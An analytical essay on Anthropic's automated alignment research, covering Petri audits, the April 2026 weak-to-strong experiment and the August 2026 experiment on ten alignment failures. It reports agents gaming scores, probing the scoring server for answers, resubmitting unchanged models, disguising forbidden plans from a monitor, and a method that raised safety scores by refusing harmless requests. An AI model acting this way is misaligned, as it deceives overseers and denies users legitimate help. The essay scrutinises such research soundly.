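Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The audits have also become larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method used for Mythos Preview, reports that by April 2026 Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions on each model. People wrote the roughly 1,150 starting scenarios, and AI systems played them out and scored about 30 kinds of behaviour.

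The layout of Anthropic's system cards roughly shows how much of the assessment is automated. One 2026 card lists the main behavioural evidence under three headings: experience from pilot use, a review of the training data, and the automated audit. The pilot evidence consists of informal staff reports and automated monitoring of what the model did inside the company. Further chapters cover specialised tests and interpretability. Most of the evidence about how the model behaves in a wide range of situations therefore comes from AI systems that test or monitor it. The staff reports are more anecdotal, but they come from real work, where the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested.

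Claude has also reviewed the assessments themselves. The same card has a section of about two pages headed "Claude's review of this assessment", and another card has a shorter review under the same heading. A model that can read the draft and the evidence behind it might well notice an exaggerated claim or a missing result, and publishing its comments makes them harder for Anthropic to ignore. The review offers less protection against the most serious failure, an assessment that misses the model's hidden goal, because a model with such a goal would have a reason to approve that assessment.

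Anthropic bases some of its most prominent safety claims on automated audit scores. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it called the model its most aligned to date, based on the audit. When it released Mythos 5, it cited the automated assessment in telling customers that the model's level of misbehaviour was low and similar to Opus 4.8's.

Despite both results, Anthropic soon raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The audits had covered many kinds of misbehaviour, but events outside them did more to change the estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

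For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic added a large test for one of these dangers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This kind of test has a clear outcome, so it depends less on a judge model's opinion. But a model could still stay inside the sandbox because it recognises that it is being tested.

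METR, the UK AI Security Institute and a firm called Frontier Design also tested the model before its release. Their findings are the evidence least likely to be shaped by the habits of Claude judges and Anthropic's staff. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the AI Security Institute also now develops Petri with Meridian Labs, building on Anthropic's original work, so an outside group can change the scenarios and choose its own judges.

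After this testing, people at Anthropic still have to judge what the results mean for overall risk, because no audit score determines the answer by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the company gathers a great deal of data but ultimately makes these decisions on "vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low.

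Anthropic has also begun to use audit scores as targets for research. In its August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures, agents tried to improve models' scores on measures that included Petri, which Anthropic calls only a proxy for real-world misalignment. Amodei's warning about training a model to produce a clean interpretability scan applies to these scores too.

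## The April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong supervision

In an experiment that Anthropic published on 14 April 2026, agents proposed and tested new training methods instead of auditing existing models. Guided by a numerical score, they beat the researchers' own result by a wide margin, but one of their better methods made no measurable difference to a commercial Claude model.

The technical report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives a practical motive. Alignment researchers have more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and the time they spend on well-specified problems takes them away from vaguer ones that need human judgment more.

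### A stand-in for supervising more capable AI

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Collin Burns and colleagues studied the problem this way in 2023, and two of them, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also worked on the April experiment.

Using two models lets researchers measure something they could not measure with a superhuman system. They choose a task with known answers, keep those answers out of the strong model's training, and then check how much it learned from a teacher that is often wrong. The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

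PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

"Student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher. The ceiling is the accuracy of another copy of the strong model trained on the correct answers, according to EleutherAI, a research group that has also worked on the problem.

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A student that reaches 64.6% has closed 4.6 of those points and scores 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has closed 19.4 and scores 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

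PGR is a relative measure. If the ceiling in this example were only 62%, a student could score 0.97 by improving on its teacher by less than two points. A student that matched the 80% ceiling would get a perfect score but still be wrong one time in five.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers used two small open-weights Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The gap between them was large, the teacher did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

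Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, with code for training models and the researchers' versions of existing methods. The agents could post findings on a shared forum and exchange code through a storage system. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server to get a PGR. It could do this any number of times.

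The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, they suggested that one use interpretability tools and that another change how much weight each training example received. The agents then decided for themselves what to try.

### The result and the human baseline

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

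- training the student on all of the teacher's labels
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- drawing out what the student already knew, without using labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge

Their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

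The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, roughly a seventh of the agents' total. The $18,000 also excludes the considerable human work of building the datasets and scoring system.

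The agents' score may also be somewhat inflated. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned their test data into validation data, which developers use to choose between methods. When someone picks the best of many attempts on the same data, luck accounts for part of that attempt's lead.

However, 0.23 was not an obviously careless result. EleutherAI tested several changes to the basic method and found only one that might consistently improve on it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents can search for solutions quickly and cheaply when success is easy to measure, but much weaker evidence of how they would compare with researchers who had as many hours and the same freedom to invent methods.

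### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simplest trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68. A more complex method, "EM posterior", scored 0.78. The researchers later tried EM posterior on Claude, which makes it the most important method for judging the experiment.

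EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating missing information and updating a model with those estimates. Here the missing information is which answer is really better. The method treats each of the teacher's labels as a report that might be mistaken:

1. It asks the strong model, before any training, which of the two answers is better. It repeats the question in several wordings and with the answers in both orders, and records how strongly the model leans each way. Together these leanings give a first estimate of the right answer.
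2. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong about pairs of this kind. It considers how confident the teacher is, which way the strong model leans, how steady that leaning is across wordings, and whether the two models agree. It needs no correct answers for this, because it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
3. It combines the first estimate with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule, which weighs each by its reliability.
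4. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities. The trained student then supplies better estimates than the original model did, and the method goes through the calculation and training again, for two rounds in all.

For example, suppose the strong model's leanings give answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the probability that A is better falls to about 61%, and the method picks A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, it falls to about 21%, and the method picks B.

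The method can work well when the strong model can already come close to the right answer, but otherwise the method has little basis for correcting the teacher.

### Other tasks and a commercial model

The researchers applied the agents' two best methods for the chat task to mathematics and coding to see whether they also worked there. In these tasks, the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves.

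The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own first answers, which were much weaker for code.

The researchers then tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Sonnet's base model, the version before post-training, did not favor either answer strongly enough for the method to correct many labels.

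Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge. They had asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

Accounts of this trial differ on which method it used. Anthropic's summary states that it used the agents' most effective method, and both Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeat this. But the technical report identifies the method as EM posterior, which scored 0.78 on the small models, compared with 0.97 for the best method. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer in one attempt, but not whether the best method would have done better.

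### Starting points and workflows

For comparison, the researchers ran another team of nine agents without assigning them different directions. This team progressed more slowly and ended at almost triple the human baseline, which puts it below 0.69.

To see why, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this loss of variety "entropy collapse". The vague starting points largely prevented it.

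More detailed instructions made the agents less effective. In earlier trials, the researchers had prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, testing it and running the full training. Agents that followed it rushed untested ideas into full experiments, while agents without a workflow often ran a small test first.

The researchers also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. These clustered around a few themes, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice.

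Agents learned more from each other when the system copied all the team's findings into every sandbox than when they used a keyword search, which found only what they already knew to look for. These results about workflows, idea lists and sharing are more tentative than the comparison of starting points, because Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

### Gaming the score

The agents also reward-hacked in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data. For example, the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer.

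The coding solutions came from several language models. One agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models' solutions were more often correct. Other agents ran the code against tests. These methods all produced accurate predictions but gave no information about how to learn from a weak teacher.

Other hacks exploited the scoring server. An agent could change a single prediction, resubmit the set, and learn the correct answer from whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation.

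Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the hacks it describes. The researchers also patched the system, but the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

Even tests on less familiar problems did not reliably expose the shortcuts in math and coding, because those problems contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat task, which was harder to cheat on, and recommended checking any promising method on entirely new datasets.

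People can disqualify only the hacks they notice. The best evidence that the winning method was not an undetected hack is that it scored 0.94 in mathematics, even though the agents had developed it for a different task.

### Can volume replace research taste?

Research taste is a sense of which ideas are worth trying. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggested that models with poor taste could try many things and keep what works. Anthropic draws a similar lesson from the experiment. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and someone relying on taste might never have tried them. Wen and colleagues question whether taste matters if it only means choosing directions that produce good results, since trying a variety of directions might be enough.

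The team without assigned directions is evidence against this, because its agents did not produce enough variety by themselves. Clark considers the choice of directions "the only meaningful role a human played". This understates the human contribution, since people also chose the problem, built the datasets and disqualified results obtained by cheating. But each suggested direction was only about a phrase long, and researchers might be able to supply many of those with little effort.

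Making many attempts is useful only if failures are easy to recognise. The forum post *Takes on automating alignment* cites the experiment as evidence that models do especially well on long tasks when they get quick feedback on their progress. The agents got a score for every attempt, and each training run took less than two hours. An alignment team testing methods on a commercial model could make far fewer attempts, and would still need research taste to choose them.

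The failed trial on Sonnet 4 shows another limit. Searching on small models selects ideas that suit small models, however large the search, and can discard ideas that would work on larger models. For instance, methods using reinforcement learning mostly failed in the experiment, but Wen and colleagues think they might succeed with more capable models.

### Evaluation as the bottleneck

The experiment supports Anthropic's suggestion that evaluation could become the main bottleneck. The agents raised the score almost to its maximum in five days, but a high score on small models did not guarantee an improvement in Claude.

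Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets and fields to work on at once, so that tricks specific to one of them raise their scores less. This should help with shortcuts in the data, but a commercial developer also cares about things that are harder to score, such as whether a new method runs efficiently on the available hardware and fits the company's existing systems.

People designed the score in this experiment. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design their own measures eventually, and warn that a flaw in one would spread to all the research that relies on it. Such a flaw might also be harder for people to notice than one in a human-designed measure.

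*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a paper by other researchers, describes a run with a weak evaluation, in which language models judged agents' work on an open-ended task. The agents resubmitted identical work to try to get a higher score by chance, and continued after the researchers told them to stop. In the researchers' best runs, the agents generally did not prioritize raising the score. Automated research may therefore need agents that focus less on the score, as well as better evaluations.

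### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

Anthropic also chose this problem for a longer-term reason. Weak-to-strong supervision is a crisp task when researchers know the right answers, but it is meant for cases where they don't. If agents discovered much better methods that worked across many fields, researchers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzy tasks. Anthropic's example is judging how well Claude plans a research project. Human judgments would be the weak labels, and the trained model's judgments would be more accurate than those labels.

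The argument has three steps: agents find a method on tasks with known answers, the method also works on tasks without them, and the resulting model helps with research that nobody could score before. The April experiment provides good evidence for the first step on small models. The tests in mathematics and coding give some support to the second, but those tasks also had known answers.

The failed trial damages this argument more than it damages Anthropic's other claims. The method failed even though the task was close to the original, with the model still choosing between two chat answers. Moving from chat preferences to research plans would be a much larger change. A single trial with simple scoring can't show that this is impossible, but the argument depends on methods that transfer reliably, and the experiment did not produce one that transferred to Claude.

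People would also struggle to tell whether the second step had succeeded. In the experiment, the researchers noticed the failure because they could score Sonnet 4. On a fuzzy task, they could not calculate PGR, because nobody has the correct answers needed to measure the student's accuracy or train the ceiling model. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that researchers cannot directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on that task. They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result, or improve human judgment of the task itself.

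EM posterior can correct a teacher's errors when they follow a pattern that the strong model's knowledge helps reveal. But on a fuzzy task, people may all share a mistaken idea of what good research looks like, and the strong model may have learned the same idea from their writing. The model would then agree with the mistaken labels, and the method would treat that agreement as evidence that the labels were right.

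### "Alien science"

Agents may find ideas that people would not have thought of, and Anthropic worries that these could eventually become too hard for people to verify. It calls this possible outcome "alien science".

The April results show only mildly alien ideas. Wen and colleagues cite Overlap Density, a method that scored 0.75, as an example. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model internally groups similar examples. The method is an unusual combination of familiar statistical tools, such as checking whether an example's nearest neighbours have the same label. The researchers found the agents' methods much quicker to understand and check than to invent.

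They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. A method could then keep raising the score after people had stopped understanding why it worked. They suggest also training agents to make their work easy for people to understand. That could help, but Bowkis and colleagues' concern about human approval also applies here. An agent rewarded when reviewers feel they understand its work might learn to write convincing explanations instead of accurate ones.

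The trial on Sonnet 4 illustrates why understanding a method matters even when the method is harmless. The researchers knew that EM posterior depended on the strong model's initial leanings, so they could examine those leanings, find them too weak, and suggest asking the question differently. If nobody had understood the method, they would have had no good way to decide whether to fix or abandon it when the score did not improve.

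## The August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures

The agents in April worked on one research problem and were judged by one score. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude agents the job of training a known fault out of a model, which is closer to the everyday work of an AI company (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). This is a form of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how it behaves.

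The researchers chose ten faults that already had public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. For each fault, they targeted a small open-weights model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

### How the agents worked

Each run dealt with one fault and lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

1. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web for earlier work and write a shared survey. Each entry is a recipe with enough detail for someone to reproduce the method.
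2. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 then work side by side. Each one reads the survey and the latest results, compares a few candidate methods, and writes up its choice as a short paper with the training objective, the data and at least five references. The system freezes the paper before training starts, so the agent can't adjust its reasoning to fit the result.
3. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that has the target imitate Claude or any larger model. Another monitor rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
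4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model. The agents know which benchmarks count towards the score, but they never see the test cases.
6. The result and the code go onto a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranks every method tried so far. The agent then starts a new session, with a memory file of its earlier attempts, and returns to the second step.

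The ban on imitation makes the experiment harder and more informative. Without it, an agent could have written a thousand well-behaved answers and trained the target model to copy them, which would mostly have shown that Claude behaves well. Imitation would also be of little use to a developer whose target model is more capable than the automated researcher.

Extracting answers from the scoring server, as agents did in April, was also much harder because agents now had to submit a whole trained model and got back only overall figures for each benchmark.

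### The score

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the distance to a perfect score the training has covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the target's score before the agent trains it, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The formula resembles the one for PGR in the April experiment, except that the ceiling is a perfect score rather than the score a well-trained model could reach.

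Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gaps they closed. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. A method that closes 0.5, 0.75 and 0.1 of the gaps scores 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.45. If the third benchmark stays at its baseline, the score is 0, however well the method does on the other two.

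This makes it hard to get a good score by doing well on just one test. On sycophancy, for example, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on a test of flattering feedback and 33% on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy. Its overall score was 26%, so it must have done even worse on the remaining test.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens without this protection. One team of agents used a single benchmark to work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It also worked well on one benchmark it hadn't encountered, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a second and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark all improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on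 the others.

### Results on the ten faults

The agents improved the score on every fault, by very different amounts.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
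| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
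| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark from the agents. On all ten, the top method on the leaderboard did better than the original model. They chose hidden benchmarks that test the same cause of the fault in new material. For example, they tested a method for reducing lying under pressure on new kinds of pressure, but not on lying when instructed to, which they regard as a separate mechanism that may need its own fix.

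For each fault, they then took the leading method with the best hidden score and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods improved the larger models too. This is encouraging after April, when a method failed to transfer to Claude, but the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

The cleanest test was an audit with Petri, because nobody had used its results to choose between methods. The agents' methods made the models safer on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. But the audit scores improved less than one might expect from the benchmark figures. The method that had closed 82% of the benchmark gap lowered the deception score from 7.5 to 5.7, on a scale where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, a difference within the margin of error. The prompt injection score fell much further, from 8.7 to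 2.1, but a method from the middle of the leaderboard reached 2.5.

So for these two faults, most of the safety gain came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and the long search after that added little that Petri could detect. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have stopped providing useful information, or that such small models can't become much safer. They audited only four methods for each fault, which is too few to decide between these explanations.

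### What the fixes cost

An agent's method also had to pass a capability check covering college-level knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction-following. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the appendix to the full report shows that scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten faults. For five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking method, which had the best safety score of all, also lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points.

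These methods passed because the check rejected only drops too large to be explained by chance, which meant roughly 11 to 13 points with a few hundred questions per test. Any one of the ten falls in instruction-following could be noise, but it is unlikely that all of them were. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

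### How the winning deception method works

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. But it may give the wrong capital if a user offers it a tip for a pleasing answer, or writes that the capital is Sydney and asks it to continue the passage. The agent that fixed this named its method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing".

The method records the model's answers to plain questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when the questions come with pressure. Every answer in the training data is the model's own, so the method adds no knowledge and only makes the model report what it already believes.

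A model trained this way could learn to contradict whatever it reads. To prevent this, the agent wrote pairs of examples that were identical except for one planted statement, which was true in one and false in the other. If the statement was false, the model had to correct it and then give the right answer; if it was true, the model had to agree and carry on. The model can therefore only learn to respond to whether the statement is true.

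The agent also foresaw that the model might, as a side effect, start ignoring harmless requests added to a question, such as a request for a particular format. So it included examples in which the model obeys such requests, and used a program to confirm that the answers complied. This was sensible but evidently not enough, since deception was still one of the five faults with a large fall in instruction-following.

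### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and each had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

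The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. The team of five agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea, or about 32 hours of combined work. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison has two serious weaknesses, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge both. First, the human researchers submitted written plans and never saw a score, so they could not test and improve their ideas. The score is a geometric mean, so a single benchmark that fails to improve reduces it to zero. This happened often, and at least one human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero on only four of the seven faults. Second, the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflates it, as in April.

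Anthropic chose an especially flattering version of the comparison for its summary. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas, including the bad ones. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one, so the best human idea must have closed more than 60% of the gap.

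That human idea was also very similar to the agent's. The researcher proposed training the model towards its own honest answers, and added cases where the pressure favoured the truth so that the model would not learn to resist pressure every time. The main difference was that the researcher focused on questions where the model had already given in, while the agent relied on its matched pairs. The agents' advantage on deception therefore probably came more from repeated testing than from a better original idea.

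### Did human ideas help as a starting point?

In another 30 runs, the researchers started the agents with one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. They did about as well as agents in 30 runs that started without a human idea.

On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of the five agents a different human idea to start from. This made the early attempts more varied, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better. In April, giving the agents different starting points had helped a great deal. The August agents all read the same survey and could copy the leading method's code, which may have led them to similar methods regardless of where they started.

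Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. But the agents still depended on published work for direction. Every run began with a survey of that work, nearly all of it presumably by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published technique, and on power seeking 95% used another. When the researchers removed the survey from agents without internet access, the sycophancy score fell from 29% to 21%, although this rests on one run of each kind. Clubic reports that Jack Clark has become more doubtful of very rapid self-improvement in the near term because of the agents' lack of creativity.

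The researchers also tried to make the agents more original by approving a method only if a Claude judge considered it sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary run at the point of comparison. In the Petri audit, however, it did worse than the ordinary method and hardly better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed the same, but the audit result was much better.

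### Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

In the main experiment, a strong model corrected much weaker ones. For automated alignment research to keep up with AI progress, today's models must also be able to help align more capable successors. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

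They made several changes to the procedure. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults together, because fixing one can make another worse. The score came from Petri instead of the public benchmarks. They rejected any method that made a fault significantly worse, or that made the model more inclined to suspect a test or to refuse harmless requests. To keep the work fast, they limited Sonnet 5 to creating training data rather than inventing new training methods.

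A single Sonnet 5 agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the measured safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%, so the agent achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement by this measure.

The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, according to the full report. Anthropic's summary gives the number as "just over 2,000", which Clubic rounds to 2,000. The summary also calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure uses more than 30 million, but it also has to do far more than improve ten scores on one audit. The early version of Opus had also already learned something from its initial training, so the result was not due to the 2,400 examples alone.

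There are other reasons to be cautious about the 65%. It is the best result from more than 50 attempts, on the audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, while the released model had to meet many other requirements. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of how companies make models more capable. It is also unclear exactly what the audit measured. They write that it covered all ten faults, but the appendix they cite for the set-up lists a different ten for two related runs. That list includes self-harm and child safety but omits power seeking and reward hacking, which matter most for loss of control.

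Those related runs show why the rule about refusals was necessary. Twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week on each of two larger open-weights models, again trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 22%. Another method scored 48%, but it did so by making the model refuse more harmless requests. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed for that reason. Selecting by the safety score alone would have produced a model that was safer mainly because it was less useful.

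The test is a promising start towards showing that a weaker AI system can align a stronger one, but the two models were close in ability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 also relied on Petri's audit, rather than its own judgment, to determine whether Opus had become safer, so a future model that recognised the audit could mislead a weaker researcher.

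### Cheating and who judged it

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods from the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 read each record in pieces and rated how suspicious it was, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged records in full. They confirmed cheating or attempted cheating in 39 records (2.4%).

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed proposals. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

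The low number is reassuring about the results but less so about the agents, because some of them planned how to deceive a reviewer. The number also depends on Claude's judgment of its own work, since the model that confirmed the cases had also done the research. Records that raised no suspicion on the first reading were not read again. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write its intention to cheat into its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

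### The change of title

The August report's title includes the claim that automated researchers "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures". By November the paper was also circulating as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The preprint with this second title also dates from August, so the title may have changed early. Chen and colleagues do not explain the change.

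Other changes also narrow the paper's claims. The first abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", which the later one changes to "largely preserving", a better fit for the falls in instruction-following. The later abstract also specifies that the human researchers developed "one-shot methods". The new title drops the claim of reliability and limits the result to faults that researchers already know how to describe and measure. The experiments and main figures are the same, and the new title describes them more accurately.

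### Research that people cannot check

The limit in the new title also matters for Bowkis and colleagues' objection that people may miss serious errors in automated research. They distinguish such errors from a failure to find a way to align the next model, in which case developers would at least know they had failed.

Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to judge whether a fix worked. This method was fairly reliable for their ten alignment failures, because the fixes also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

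People still decided which benchmarks measured each fault, after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. Language models graded some of the answers. In the test on Opus 4.8, which was the closest to real use, Petri's AI judge determined the entire score.

The study also contains small examples of the error that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The prompt-injection method with the 71% score looked like a success until the researchers tried it on other benchmarks. The more original sycophancy method looked better than the ordinary one until it was audited with Petri. The 48% score on the larger model looked impressive until the refusals were counted. In each case the researchers had a second measurement to compare with the first, but they may not have one for judging whether a very capable model is scheming.

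Chen and colleagues recognise that their method does not work on faults too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They add that some faults may appear only during tasks that last for days, so agents could test far fewer fixes, and safety research might then progress more slowly than capabilities research. One of their proposals is to train a model on the faults of past generations to forecast which new faults the next generation will have. People could check its forecasts against existing models. It is a fuzzy question whether the forecasts would still be right for a much more capable model, and researchers would have to rely on the answer before they could check it.

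## How much research Claude does by Anthropic's own figures

The April and August experiments tested Claude on problems that Anthropic had set up for the purpose. The company has also published figures on Claude's share of its everyday research and engineering. These figures cover AI development in general, so readers have to infer a good deal about alignment research. Anthropic produced most of the figures from its own records, staff polls and models.

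### Code and output

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run programs. Anthropic's leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

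The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small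 sample and the way it framed the questions (METR, 2026).

Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code succeeded at tasks from staff. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if Claude had clearly done the job without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this would normally take two to three days. Nobody had told Claude where to look, but the fix was easy to check because the jobs stopped crashing.

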